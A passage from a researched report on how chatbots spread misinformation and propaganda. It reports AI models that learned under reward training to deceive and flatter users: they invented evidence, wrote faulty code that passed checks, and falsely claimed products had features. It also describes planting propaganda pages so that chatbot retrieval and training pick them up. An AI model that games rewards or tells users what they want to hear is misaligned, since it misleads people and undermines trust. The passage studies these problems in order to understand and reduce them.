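When a model was trained by RLHF with a reward model based on ordinary chatbot users' preferences, judges' approval of its answers rose by 9.4 percentage points while its accuracy barely changed. The judges accepted 46.7 percent of wrong answers before the training and 70.2 percent afterwards. The model had learnt to select evidence that suited its answers or invent it. In a similar test on programming, where the reward depended on the two simplest checks of each program, the model learnt to write faulty programs that passed the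 judges' own checks.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, found major bugs in that paper's code. In the one setting they reran, the bugs had prevented the model from learning to be correct, so it could raise its score only by being more persuasive. When they fixed the bugs and used a newer model, RLHF greatly improved accuracy and the misleading behaviour did not appear.

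This removes most of the support for Wen and colleagues' figures, although Chandna and colleagues did not rerun the other two settings. They also say that they don't dispute the general claim that optimising for human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead. Their correction suggests that this incentive matters most when a model can't find the right answer, because persuasion is then its only way to raise its score.

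*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) provides a stronger result from a simulated shop. It compared small Llama models before and after RLHF that rewarded users' immediate satisfaction. In the simulation, a shopper wants a product with a certain feature but can see only the prices, while the assistant has a table of features for three products. The researchers varied the table's information about the cheapest product and counted how often the assistant claimed that this product had the feature.

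| What the table said about the feature | Claimed the product had it, before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product has it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

After training, the assistant recommended the feature almost regardless of the facts. It also became more popular, and more than 80 percent of its answers received the top rating.

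Liang and colleagues tested whether the training had confused the model about which products had the feature. They asked it in multiple-choice form and treated the probability the model gave to "yes" as its belief. They calculated an index that is 0 when a model's claims follow its beliefs perfectly (or reverse them perfectly) and 1 when the two are unrelated. The index rose by 0.285 after the training. The model's beliefs had changed much less than its claims, so it could still largely identify which products had the feature but no longer reported this reliably. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used the word "bullshit" for speech that is indifferent to the truth in this way.

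This differs from the planted falsehoods that Slocum and colleagues studied, where training changed what the model treated as true. Here the correct information is still in the model, so a better reward might be enough to fix the problem.

RLHF also made the assistant more likely to mislead shoppers with statements that were literally true but left out something important. The harm these statements did to buyers' decisions nearly doubled. The changes were smaller on political questions, where vague qualifiers rose by about 10 percent and misleading true statements by about 4 percent.

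The shop is an extreme case because the users rated the assistant before they could discover that the product lacked the feature. But people who ask about politics are often in the same position.

### Training for sales, votes and engagement

Advertisers and campaigns have a more direct reason than chatbot developers to reward persuasion. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested the effects of rewarding it in two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B. Each model wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about real news articles, with two versions of each. GPT-4o mini then played 20 people, who commented on the versions and chose between them. El and Zou trained the model on the version that most of these simulated people preferred. In a second method, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments.

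GPT-4o checked the messages against the source material. The table gives the percentage of messages GPT-4o flagged before training and after training with the second method.

| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.91 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.60 |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.70 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 |
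| Populist rhetoric in campaign statements | 26.69 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.97 |
| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.66 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 5.53 |
| Encouragement of harmful behaviour in posts | 1.60 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.37 |

El and Zou's most striking figure, a 188.6 percent increase in disinformation in social media posts, is Qwen's rise from 1.66 to 4.79 percent, or about three more false posts in every hundred. In the same test, Llama's rate fell by more than a quarter, even though the audience liked its posts better after training. Winning attention evidently doesn't always require falsehoods. The other increases are mostly modest, but they appeared in both models, even though the researchers had explicitly told the models to stay truthful.

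Some of the falsehoods were small. A news article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, and the trained model wrote 80 in its post. A sales pitch described a watch case as silicone, though the product description did not mention silicone. El and Zou call the false death toll disinformation, but in the ordinary sense of the word it is misinformation, since nobody wanted the model to change the number.

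Simulated audiences may not react as people do. El and Zou tested Llama's sales pitches on people, who preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2 percent. They did not run the same check for votes or engagement. A developer who rewarded measured changes in people's opinions, rather than a choice between two messages, might get a model that is more persuasive and less accurate.

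### OpenAI withdraws an update

In April 2025, OpenAI made this kind of mistake in an update to GPT‑4o, a model that hundreds of millions of people used. OpenAI combines many reward signals in training, some for whether an answer is correct, helpful or safe, and others for whether users like it. The weight given to each signal determines how the model behaves. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

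OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal and several other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately.

Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. But the standard tests looked good, none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on the release measured sycophancy, and a small group of ordinary users who tried the model seemed to like it. OpenAI trusted the users over the experts, which it later called "the wrong call". The user trial was a weak check because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as the new reward signal, so a model that had learnt to please people would do well in it.

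OpenAI concluded that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. It also promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release.

This is good evidence that rewards can change a model in ways its developer doesn't want. It is weaker evidence about misinformation, because OpenAI described the model flattering users and encouraging anger and doubts but did not count false statements. OpenAI also did not publish a test with the thumbs signal removed, so outsiders can't tell how much that signal contributed.

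### Warmth and accuracy

The April update was partly meant to improve ChatGPT's personality. Personality training can make a model less accurate even without a reward signal. For *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) took 1,617 real conversations and had the chatbot's replies rewritten in a warmer style with the same content. They then fine-tuned five models, including GPT-4o, on the rewritten conversations.

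The warm models' error rate was on average 7.43 percentage points higher than the original models'. The increase was 8.6 points on medical questions and 5.2 points on a test of whether models promote conspiracy theories. When the user stated a false belief ("What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London."), the gap between the warm and original models was 11 points. The gap was also wider than usual when users said they were sad.

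Any fine-tuning can damage a model, so the researchers trained two of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. Those models did about as well as the originals or better. The warm models also kept nearly all of their general knowledge and mathematical ability, so the training probably hadn't just made them worse at everything. Prompts asking for warmth had similar but weaker and less consistent effects.

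Nobody told the warm models to agree with falsehoods, and the rewriting was supposed to preserve the content. Perhaps warm people in the pretraining text contradict others less often, and the models learned that pattern along with the tone. If so, a company could make its chatbot less truthful by making it friendlier, even if it collected no ratings.

### Different facts for different users

If approval shapes a chatbot's political answers, the chatbot should give different answers to people with different politics. *AI Pandering* (Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues, 2026) tested this on ChatGPT-4o and Grok in January and February 2026. The researchers had a DeepSeek model play five characters, ranging from a right-wing populist to an anti-establishment progressive, in three tones, and ran each combination 100 times. The characters argued with the chatbots about immigration, elections and vaccines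 without stating their ideology outright.

*AI Pandering* reports that the chatbots moved towards the character's initial view in 60 to 90 percent of conversations. They also recommended different news sources to different characters.

At the end of each session, with the earlier conversation still in place, the researchers asked every character's chatbot the same factual questions, including whether many illegal immigrants had voted in the 2020 presidential election. ChatGPT gave an explicit "no" in about 60 to 70 percent of its answers to the most conservative character, compared with over 85 percent for the centrist and liberal ones. Grok did so in about 65 percent of its answers to the most conservative character and 75 percent for the liberal ones.

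The remaining answers were typically softer rather than false. They mentioned "concerns" or "allegations" before saying investigators had found no evidence, or said there was no credible evidence of widespread fraud. This is closer to slant than misinformation, although a user who already believed in the fraud might take the softer wording as partial agreement.

Both chatbots were much firmer on science. When asked whether vaccines do more harm than good, ChatGPT said no almost every time, whoever was asking. Both chatbots nearly always attributed global warming to human activity. Bisbee and colleagues suggest that the chatbots hedged less because the consensus is strong and the questions were blunt. But when they asked for a confidence score from 0 to 100 instead, the chatbots gave different characters different numbers for the same facts.

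These effects are probably larger than most users would see. Bisbee and colleagues call them a ceiling because their characters expressed their politics more clearly and consistently than real people do. They also analysed 7,674 political conversations between real people and older ChatGPT models, scoring the user's and ChatGPT's vocabulary from −1 (all liberal terms, such as "undocumented worker") to +1 (all conservative terms, such as "illegal immigrant"). When a user's score was one point higher, ChatGPT's was about 0.32 points higher. However, people also match each other's words out of politeness, and doing so is very different from accepting someone's factual claims.

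The audit doesn't show that reward signals caused the differences. That would require comparing the models before and after reward training, as Liang and colleagues did with Llama, and outsiders can't do that with ChatGPT or Grok. Other research suggests the causes are mixed. In 2026, MIT researchers gave five models real users' earlier conversations as context, with an average of 90 queries per person. The models tended to become more agreeable, particularly when a model had condensed the conversations into a profile of the user. But random text from invented conversations, which contained no information about the user, also made some models more agreeable.

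### Rewards for accuracy

The reward formula favours higher-scoring answers, whether they are true or false. In the earlier example, raters scored the false death toll 0.5 above the accurate answer. If the developer adds a second signal that gives the accurate answer one extra point, the false answer ends up 0.5 behind. Its weight becomes 0.20 × exp(−2), or about 0.027, against 0.80 for the accurate answer. Its probability then falls from 20 percent to about 3 percent, whereas without the second signal it would rise to 65 percent.

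Chandna and colleagues' corrected experiment is encouraging because accuracy improved with a reward model that only imitated general human preferences. It was apparently enough that the raters preferred right answers to wrong ones somewhat more often than not, and that the model had a fair chance of finding the right answer. Kalai and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which RLHF and related methods reduced common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

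Two of the consumer chatbots that Modi, Alex and colleagues tested refused all 90 requests for health disinformation, which shows that developers can make models resist some kinds of pressure from users. The firmness on vaccines in the AI Pandering audit also suggests this. Neither result isolates the effect of rewards, because filters and hidden instructions could also have contributed.

Rewarding models for admitting uncertainty also looks feasible. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) summarises evidence that larger models can judge reasonably well whether their own answers are right, at least on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. Penalising confident errors would therefore encourage models to use information they already have.

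The harder problem is deciding what counts as accurate. A program can check a proof or run a piece of code, and doctors can agree on a marking scheme for most medical questions. For questions about a disputed war, the developer has to choose which sources or experts to treat as authoritative. A mistake in that choice would push every user towards the same falsehood, whereas rewarding approval tends to produce errors that vary from user to user.

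### Is this systematic misinformation?

These falsehoods have a consistent cause, which is one requirement for calling misinformation systematic. Liang and colleagues could show this cause directly by comparing the same model before and after training. However, the falsehoods often have no consistent political direction.

Suppose a chatbot tells 30 of every 100 supporters of Arland that Belmark started the war, and tells 30 of every 100 supporters of Belmark that Arland did. If the two groups are the same size, the answers balance out, but three in ten users have heard what they wanted to hear instead of an accurate account. An auditor who asked the question without taking a side might find nothing wrong. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) found a related problem with standard tests of political bias, which partly measure how a model adapts to the person it infers is asking.

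It seems fair to call this systematic misinformation, as long as the accuser identifies the reward as the cause and doesn't imply a political plan. We can predict the errors once we know what the user believes, and they would recur however the user worded the question. Other errors are too erratic to qualify. The University of Arizona's *Study* describes models that went back and forth between accepting and rejecting the same false statement under repeated pressure.

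Rewarding approval can also make a chatbot's answers favor one political side by accident. If 80 of every 100 users support Arland, the same chatbot will tell 24 Arland supporters that Belmark started the war, but only 6 of the other 20 users that Arland did. Raters who mostly share one political outlook could have a similar effect. When a campaign trains a model to win votes, the model favors one side from the start because every message promotes the same candidate.

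By Fallis's standard, such falsehoods become disinformation once the developer or operator knows about them and lets them continue. OpenAI began withdrawing its update within days, but a campaign whose model invented facts might keep using the model because its messages won votes.

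## How often chatbots in use repeat propaganda

Experiments show that hidden instructions, training text and rewards can each make a model give false answers, but not how often people get such answers from the chatbots they use. To measure that, researchers run audits, in which they put a fixed set of questions to several chatbots and score the replies. Most of these audits concern Russian propaganda about Ukraine, partly because a large network of pro-Kremlin websites seems to publish material for machines to read.

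### The Pravda network

The Pravda network went online in April 2022, soon after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign disinformation, exposed it in February 2024 and traced it to TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea. By March 2025 the network had about 150 sites aimed at 49 countries, according to Sadeghi and Blachez. The sites only republish material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers. The Global Disinformation Index (2026) describes an analysis of 1,799 articles that the network's Estonian branch published over three months. The branch had repackaged state media reports, posts by military bloggers and anonymous Telegram messages as Estonian-branded pages that search engines can find.

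Hardly anybody reads these sites. One English-language site had about 955 visitors a month, and the Telegram channels linked to the network had 43 followers on average. The American Sunlight Project estimated that the network publishes at least 3.6 million articles a year. A publisher with so few readers may well be writing for search engines and for crawlers, the programs that collect web pages. John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who makes propaganda in Moscow, told a meeting there in January 2025 that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". His remark shows that Russian propagandists had the idea, but not that TigerWeb was acting on it, since a contractor paid per article would also have a reason to publish millions of pages that hardly anybody reads.

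The chatbots that Sadeghi and Blachez tested cited 92 different articles from the network, which is too few to support their claim that all 3.6 million articles "are now incorporated in the outputs of Western AI systems".

### Why looking things up is the quicker route

Planted pages can reach a chatbot through its training or through retrieval. DFRLab studied the first route by searching Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers train on. The archive held 37 English-language Pravda pages in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. Each monthly release contains about 2 billion pages, so even if one release held all 40,000, they would make up 0.002 percent of it.

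DFRLab couldn't test whether models had learnt these pages, because the training data for Llama 3.1 405B, the large open model it used, ended in December 2023. It tested older propaganda by giving the model the opening of an article and checking whether it continued with the rest. The model reproduced almost word for word an article by RT, the Russian state broadcaster, about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl, a web archive, had saved that article at least 17 times. But the model reproduced nothing from Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, although the archive held nearly 10,000 pages from one of its sites. The crawler had saved many pages from Glassbridge, a Chinese operation, without their text because of how they were built.

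So planting text for training is slow and depends partly on luck. A developer can also exclude it, as the makers of one European model did with the Pravda network's domains, according to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026). Graf and colleagues found that ordinary post-training removed most of a planted preference from their largest model, so DFRLab probably overstates the problem when it warns that only a full retraining will remove such text once it gets into a model.

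With retrieval, a page can affect answers as soon as a search engine finds it, without having to pass the developer's filters or wait for the next model. Germain's hot-dog article did so in less than a day. Retrieval also brings in very recent news, which many propagandists want to influence. The effect is also easier to undo, because the company can block the offending site. Sadeghi and Blachez doubt that blocking sites would be enough, since the network keeps adding domains and the same falsehoods appear on the sites it copies from.

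A planted page is most effective in a data void, where few reliable pages compete with it. *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (2026) gives the example of a parent who asks whether a supplement called "Ulvexa" is safe for a child. The model has probably learnt nothing about Ulvexa in training, so it searches the web, finds a handful of pages and writes a confident answer with citations. If the seller wrote most of those pages, the answer will reflect the seller's opinion. The paper also reports that a planted page is more likely to succeed when the user's question is worded in favour of the planted claim.

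A propagandist who invents an event also creates a data void, because nobody else has written about it. The void lasts until journalists or fact-checkers cover the story. A chatbot can then find their articles as well as the propaganda.

### Repeating, citing and correcting

A chatbot's answer can repeat a false claim as fact, cite a propaganda site, or report the claim and correct it, and it can do more than one of these. When Sadeghi and Blachez asked whether Trump had ordered the closure of an American military facility in Greece, one chatbot correctly replied that there was no definitive evidence, but listed three Pravda articles among its sources.

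Counting citations of Pravda sites is a poor way to estimate how many answers are false. Of the 416 answers in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, 34 cited a Pravda site and 21 supported a false claim, but only four cited a Pravda site in support of a false claim. In two-thirds of the other 30 answers that cited Pravda, the chatbot warned that the claim was unverified or tied it to known disinformation. In the remaining third, it presented the Pravda page as one side of "conflicting reports". Those answers don't endorse the claim, but they are still slanted because they give a fabrication and its refutation equal weight.

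Caveats also make answers hard to score. In *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NPR asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment. Meta AI replied that the claim came from the French magazine *Le Point*, but it came from a video that impersonated the magazine. Meta AI didn't say until the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation, so a reader who stopped before then would have been misinformed. NPR did not count such answers as successful corrections. NewsGuard counts an answer as misinformation if it repeats the claim with only a caveat urging caution.

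### What the audits found

Published estimates of how often chatbots repeat propaganda range from 5 to 57 percent. The highest comes from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank. FDD (2026) asked chatbots about 180 questions that ended with "Cite your sources" and counted citations of any "state-aligned" outlet, including Qatar's Al Jazeera. Classifying Al Jazeera as an ordinary news organisation would give a much lower figure for the same answers.

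*Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), an audit for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which researches extremism and disinformation, used a narrower definition. It counted only sources attributed to the Russian state, such as ministries, RT, and sites tied to Russian intelligence. *Systematic Evaluation of Nation-State Propaganda in LLM Outputs* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026) reports by far the largest audit. Its system automatically generates questions from Kremlin propaganda and news reports and scores the answers. The table compares these audits with the one NPR ran with NewsGuard and the two from 2025 that disagree about grooming.

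| Audit | Questions | Answers | What the auditors counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez, March 2025 | 15 false claims, three wordings each | 450 from ten chatbots | Repeated the claim | 33.55% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 13 | 416 from four chatbots | Supported the claim | 5% |
| Maristany de las Casas, October 2025 | 15, in five languages | 300 from four chatbots | Cited a Russian state-attributed source | 18% |
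| NPR, July 2026 | 15 false claims, two wordings each | 180 from six chatbots | Corrected the claim | About 75% |
| Greene and Shapiro, December 2026 | 6,000 | Nearly 90,000 from five models | Agreed with a Kremlin narrative | Below 10% |

The first two results appear to contradict each other. Alyukov and colleagues suggest that NewsGuard's questions were unusually obscure, but obscurity alone can't explain why one team found over six times as many false answers as the other. Of the 13 questions Alyukov and colleagues asked, five came from NewsGuard, another five were at least as obscure because they copied details that appeared only in Pravda stories, and just three concerned widely debunked claims.

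Part of the difference probably comes from which chatbots each study used. Alyukov and colleagues tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, while NewsGuard also included less popular services. NewsGuard didn't publish separate results for each chatbot in March 2025, but it did later that year. In those later results, Inflection's chatbot gave false answers 57 percent of the time and Perplexity's 47 percent, compared with 17 percent for Gemini, according to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025).

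Timing may matter as well. Alyukov and colleagues put their questions to the chatbots on 22 April 2025, almost seven weeks after NewsGuard published its report, which debunked several of the claims. NewsGuard argues in *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* that repeating an audit later will give different results, because chatbots find new fact-checks and companies adjust their systems. This is a reasonable defence for claims that were new in early 2025, but the Pravda network had been spreading some of its claims since 2022.

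The two teams also asked for different things. A third of NewsGuard's questions were worded as if from a "malign actor" who wanted the chatbot to produce misinformation, sometimes with instructions meant to get around its safeguards. As NewsGuard replies, real propagandists do use chatbots this way, but the false articles they request could mislead later readers, not the propagandists themselves. NewsGuard's report combines these answers with those to sincere questions and doesn't give separate rates for the three wordings, which makes it hard to tell what an ordinary user would have seen.

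Chatbots sometimes repeated propaganda in response to sincere questions too. When NewsGuard asked, "Did fighters of the Azov battalion burn an effigy of Trump?", four of the ten chatbots said yes, relying on Pravda articles about a staged video. This was a single question about a very recent claim, but its wording did not push the chatbots towards that answer.

Alyukov and colleagues asked each of their 13 questions 32 times, which is a good way to measure how much a chatbot's answers vary. Gemini contradicted itself in 17 percent of comparisons, and the other three chatbots did so in 3 or 4 percent. But repeating the questions can't show whether those 13 were unusually easy. Greene and Shapiro largely avoided this problem by using 6,000 questions. They found that models agreed with Kremlin narratives less than 10 percent of the time when the question came from a narrative the Kremlin was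 promoting, and even less often when it was an ordinary question about Ukraine. When models did present the Kremlin's perspective, they questioned it more than half the time.

This is the best evidence so far on how common the problem is, but it has limits. Automated scoring of 90,000 answers will get some wrong, particularly subtle ones. An answer can also agree with a narrative without stating a falsehood, because a narrative can include opinions and true facts. And "more than half the time" could still mean that many answers left the Kremlin's view unchallenged.

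The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models?* reports that the Institute of the Estonian Language turned off web search and asked 60 models 75 questions in three languages, covering 14 propaganda narratives. The test therefore measures how well a model recognises propaganda from its training alone, and pages planted for chatbots to find in a search can't affect the result. Claude models took the top places, with Claude Fable 5 scoring 95.2, and models from the French company Mistral came in the bottom third.

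The scorer was a Claude model, which might give higher scores to answers that resemble its own, though disinformation experts from Propastop, an Estonian group that tracks propaganda, had checked its scoring. The test is part of *Keelemudelite mõõdupuu*, a leaderboard run by the Institute of the Estonian Language, and its data is public, so outsiders can examine the results.

### How the choice of questions changes the rate

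A hypothetical example shows how much an audit's headline result can differ from what users experience. Suppose propagandists have planted several false claims about a war between Arland and Belmark, including that Belmark shelled a hospital. An auditor tests a chatbot with equal numbers of neutral questions ("Did Belmark shell the hospital?"), leading questions ("Why did Belmark shell the hospital?") and requests for propaganda ("Write an article condemning Belmark for shelling the hospital"). Users who bring up these claims mostly ask neutral questions.

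| Wording | Chance of a false answer | Share of the auditor's questions | Share of users' questions about the planted claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 10% | One third | 90% |
| Leading | 25% | One third | 9% |
| Request for propaganda | 65% | One third | 1% |

The auditor reports the plain average of the three rates, (10 + 25 + 65) / 3, or about 33 percent. For users who ask about the planted claims, the weighted average is 0.90 × 10 + 0.09 × 25 + 0.01 × 65, or about 12 percent.

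Most people who ask about the war never mention the planted claims. If one question in 100 mentions them, and the chatbot gives false answers to 11.9 percent of those questions and 0.5 percent of the rest, its overall rate of false answers is 0.01 × 11.9 + 0.99 × 0.5, or about 0.6 percent. The same chatbot has a lower rate here only because the mix of questions has changed.

The 33 percent and 0.6 percent figures can both be accurate. The first fairly measures how the chatbot performs under pressure, which its developer needs to know to improve it. The second can still mean a lot of false answers. If people ask the chatbot ten million questions about the war in a week, a rate of 0.6 percent would mean about 60,000 false answers. The mix of questions also changes with the news. In the week when the hospital story goes viral, one question in five might be about a planted claim, and the overall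 rate would rise to about 2.8 percent.

Real audits show the same effect of leading questions on a smaller scale. Maristany de las Casas found that chatbots cited Russian state-attributed sources in 11 percent of answers to neutral questions, 18 percent of answers to biased questions and 24 percent of answers to "malicious" questions, which demanded evidence for a fixed opinion. The headline figure of 18 percent is roughly the average of these three rates because the audit used equal numbers of each type of question. ChatGPT cited such sources nearly three times as often for malicious questions as for neutral ones, but Grok cited them about equally often for all three types.

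Nobody outside the companies knows what mix of questions people ask chatbots. Google told NPR that the test questions were "rare" and unrepresentative of normal use, and it may be right. Google could help settle this by publishing figures on what people ask, as Alyukov and colleagues recommend.

### Compared with a search engine

People who don't ask a chatbot about a rumour often search the web instead, where they may also find propaganda. NPR therefore put the same 30 questions to Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and the Russian search engine Yandex. It counted a search as a failure only if every relevant link on the first page repeated the falsehood uncritically. The equivalent failure for a chatbot was an answer that never challenged the falsehood.

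Chatbots failed less often than search engines did. If anything, the comparison favors the search engines, because a results page with nine false links and one true one counts as a success, even though the user might not click on the true one. Chatbots mostly cited state-controlled and state-aligned sites about as often as the search engines linked to them.

Chatbots can also do some of the checking that readers of search results must do themselves. When NPR asked ChatGPT how many people in Taiwan had signed a petition calling for the president's resignation, its answer included a note that the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, recommends asking a chatbot to look at the evidence and try again, because the second answer is usually better.

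These results are encouraging, but they can't be compared with NewsGuard's 2025 figures to measure how much chatbots have improved. The chatbots NPR tested corrected the falsehood about three-quarters of the time, while those in NewsGuard's March 2025 audit did so 48 percent of the time. But NPR asked no malign questions, used different claims and tested only the six most commonly used chatbots.

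### Where chatbots still do badly

The AI summaries above search results performed worse than chatbots in NPR's test. They corrected the false claims in most cases, but left them entirely unchallenged more often than ordinary search results did. Google's summaries usually corrected the claim, Bing's usually didn't, and DuckDuckGo's were in between. The summaries also reach people who never chose to consult an AI. Google showed one for 27 of the 30 questions, and its users can't turn the feature off. After NPR sent Microsoft the questions that Bing had failed, Bing stopped producing summaries for them, but that doesn't protect people who ask about other false stories.

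The reputable sources listed below a summary do not always support its claims. NPR cites research from Washington University in St. Louis that found the listed sources did not support about one in nine factual claims in Google's summaries. Only a small fraction of those claims were fabricated, and the rest lacked citations.

The language of the question can matter more than the choice of chatbot. Propastop's *AI as a conduit for Russian propaganda* (2026) summarises a study by NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga. The researchers asked four AI services 54 questions in three languages about Latvia's parliamentary election of 3 October 2026, over ten weeks around the vote. They collected 18,263 answers and counted those that cited at least one source from a hostile state.

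| Language of the question | Cited a source that a hostile state owns or influences | Cited a source that a hostile state owns |
|---|---|---|
| Russian | 34.6% | 17.8% |
| English | 9.8% | 6.6% |
| Latvian | 4.0% | 1.4% |

The definition roughly doubles the figure for Russian, but Russian is far ahead of the other languages either way. Maristany de las Casas found little difference between English, Spanish, French, German and Italian, with Russian state-attributed sources in 9 to 12 of every 60 answers, but that audit did not cover Russian. A chatbot that gets a question in Russian probably searches for pages in Russian, and Russian outlets publish many of those. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) found a similar effect for territorial disputes, where models' answers in different languages diverged further when the models looked up articles from state media aimed at foreigners.

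Latvia's Russian speakers may therefore get a different picture of their own election than their neighbours do, although the study's figures concern citations rather than false statements. NPR's encouraging results came from questions in English. The weakness also extends beyond propaganda. Greene and Shapiro helped test how models answered questions about voting in the 2026 American elections, and every major commercial model did much worse in Spanish.

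Breaking news is difficult for chatbots because a new story is a data void for its first hours or days. In June 2025, during Israel's war with Iran, the falsehood chatbots repeated most often in NewsGuard's monthly test was that a Chinese military cargo plane had secretly flown into Iran. NewsGuard (2025) reported a 40 percent "fail rate" for that month, which combines the 28.49 percent of answers that contained false information with the 11.51 percent in which the chatbot gave no real answer.

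Whether declining to answer is a failure depends on what the chatbot would have said instead. Axios reports that in 2024 developers had trained most chatbots to decline most questions about news and politics. By August 2025 the chatbots in NewsGuard's test answered every question, and the share of false answers had risen from 18 to 35 percent in a year. Web search let chatbots answer questions about the news, but also gave propagandists a way to influence those answers. A company could reduce false answers by making its chatbot refuse again, but the chatbot would then correct fewer falsehoods too.

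Chatbots also repeat propaganda from less obvious sources. Maristany de las Casas found that ChatGPT, when asked in Italian, Spanish and German for a list of Ukrainian war crimes, cited an English RT article that an Azerbaijani website had reposted. It listed this website alongside verified sources. DeepSeek cited VT Foreign Policy, formerly *Veterans Today*, a site known for spreading material from Russian influence operations. Grok quoted RT journalists and pro-Russian influencers on X, whom the audit didn't count because they weren't formally part of the state. Blocking RT's own website would have prevented none of this. Only two links in the audit came from the Pravda network, the best-known attempt to influence chatbots, which suggests that the network is not their main source of Russian propaganda.

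### Did anyone choose these answers?

Audits can measure how often chatbots repeat propaganda but usually can't show why. Nearly all the citations of the Pravda network that Alyukov and colleagues found came from Microsoft's Copilot. The other three chatbots could search the same web on the same day, so something about Copilot must have made the difference. It might have been Microsoft's search engine, the way Copilot ranks pages, its instructions about sources, or the model. Microsoft may have made all of those choices without considering the Pravda network.

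In Greene and Shapiro's audit, Gemini didn't cite Kremlin-linked sites, Claude almost always corrected the Kremlin's perspective, and ChatGPT rarely agreed with the Kremlin's positions. Differences like these show that companies have considerable control over how their chatbots handle propaganda, but it is again unclear which decisions produced the differences and whether the companies made those decisions with propaganda in mind.

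NPR found that Claude cited state-aligned sources more often in the answers where it failed to correct a falsehood. The sources may have caused the failures, or both may have resulted from a lack of reliable pages on the topic, which would leave Claude with worse sources to cite and less evidence against the claim. To tell which explanation is right, someone would have to block the state-aligned pages and ask the same questions again. Anthropic could do that easily, but an outsider using the ordinary chatbot cannot.

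The strongest sign of a deliberate choice comes from a small test of six models, which its author describes in the Kyiv Independent. Alice, the assistant of the Russian company Yandex, was asked about the war in Ukraine, including who started it and who committed the atrocities in Bucha. It endorsed Kremlin claims in 86 percent of its answers in Russian and refused to answer 86 percent of the time in English. The test had only seven questions, so both figures presumably mean six out of seven. Russian propaganda on the web could explain the answers in Russian, but it probably wouldn't teach a model to refuse the same questions in English. Yandex more likely added a filter or an instruction, or trained the model to refuse, and an outsider can't tell which from the answers alone.

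## Whether steered answers change what people believe

A false answer misleads the public only if people believe it. Researchers have mostly studied a slightly different question, how much people change their political opinions after talking to a chatbot instructed to persuade them. They have found large effects, but the effect almost vanished when one team hid the persuasion inside eight weeks of ordinary chatbot use. Which result is the better guide depends on how often people discuss politics with chatbots, and on whether the user or the chatbot raises the subject.

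### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues report the largest experiments in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (*Science*, December 2025). They collected 76,977 responses from 42,357 British adults. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with one of 707 political positions, discussed it with one of 19 models that the researchers had told to argue for it, and then rated their agreement again. A control group had no persuasive conversation, so an effect of 9 points means that average agreement ended up 9 points higher than in that group. Participants could leave after two turns and still be paid, but they stayed for an average of seven turns, or nine minutes.

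The researchers compared several ways of making a model more persuasive. The effects in the table are in points on the 100-point scale.

| Change | Effect without it | Effect with it | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reward model picks the replies of a small open model | 5.9 | 9.0 | 51% |
| The prompt asks for facts and evidence, not just persuasion | 8.3 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Ten times the computing power in pretraining (projected) | 10.6 | 12.2 | 15% |
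| A reward model picks the replies of commercial models | 9.8 | 10.4 | 6% |
| The model gets information about the user | 8.5 | 8.9 | 5% |

The reward model was a version of GPT-4o that the team trained on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far a person's opinion would move. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the reward model selected the one predicted to be most persuasive. This did not change the persuading model itself. The team also fine-tuned open models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations, but this added only 0.3 points, which could be chance.

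With the reward model, the small model Llama 3.1 8B persuaded people at least as well as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Hackenburg and colleagues infer that people with little computing power could build highly persuasive chatbots. That seems plausible, but the small model's result also depended on a version of GPT-4o, which chose every reply.

The prompts are more relevant to hidden instructions, because anyone who can write a system prompt can use them. The team tried eight, including ones that told the model to tell stories, appeal to the user's moral values or draw out the user's opinions first. The prompt that asked for facts and evidence worked best. The moral values prompt and the opinions prompt both did worse than telling the model to be as persuasive as it could.

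Personalisation made arguments little more persuasive, even when the model knew the user's age, politics and reasons for holding an opinion. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. An owner who wanted to sway users would therefore lose little influence by giving everyone the same arguments.

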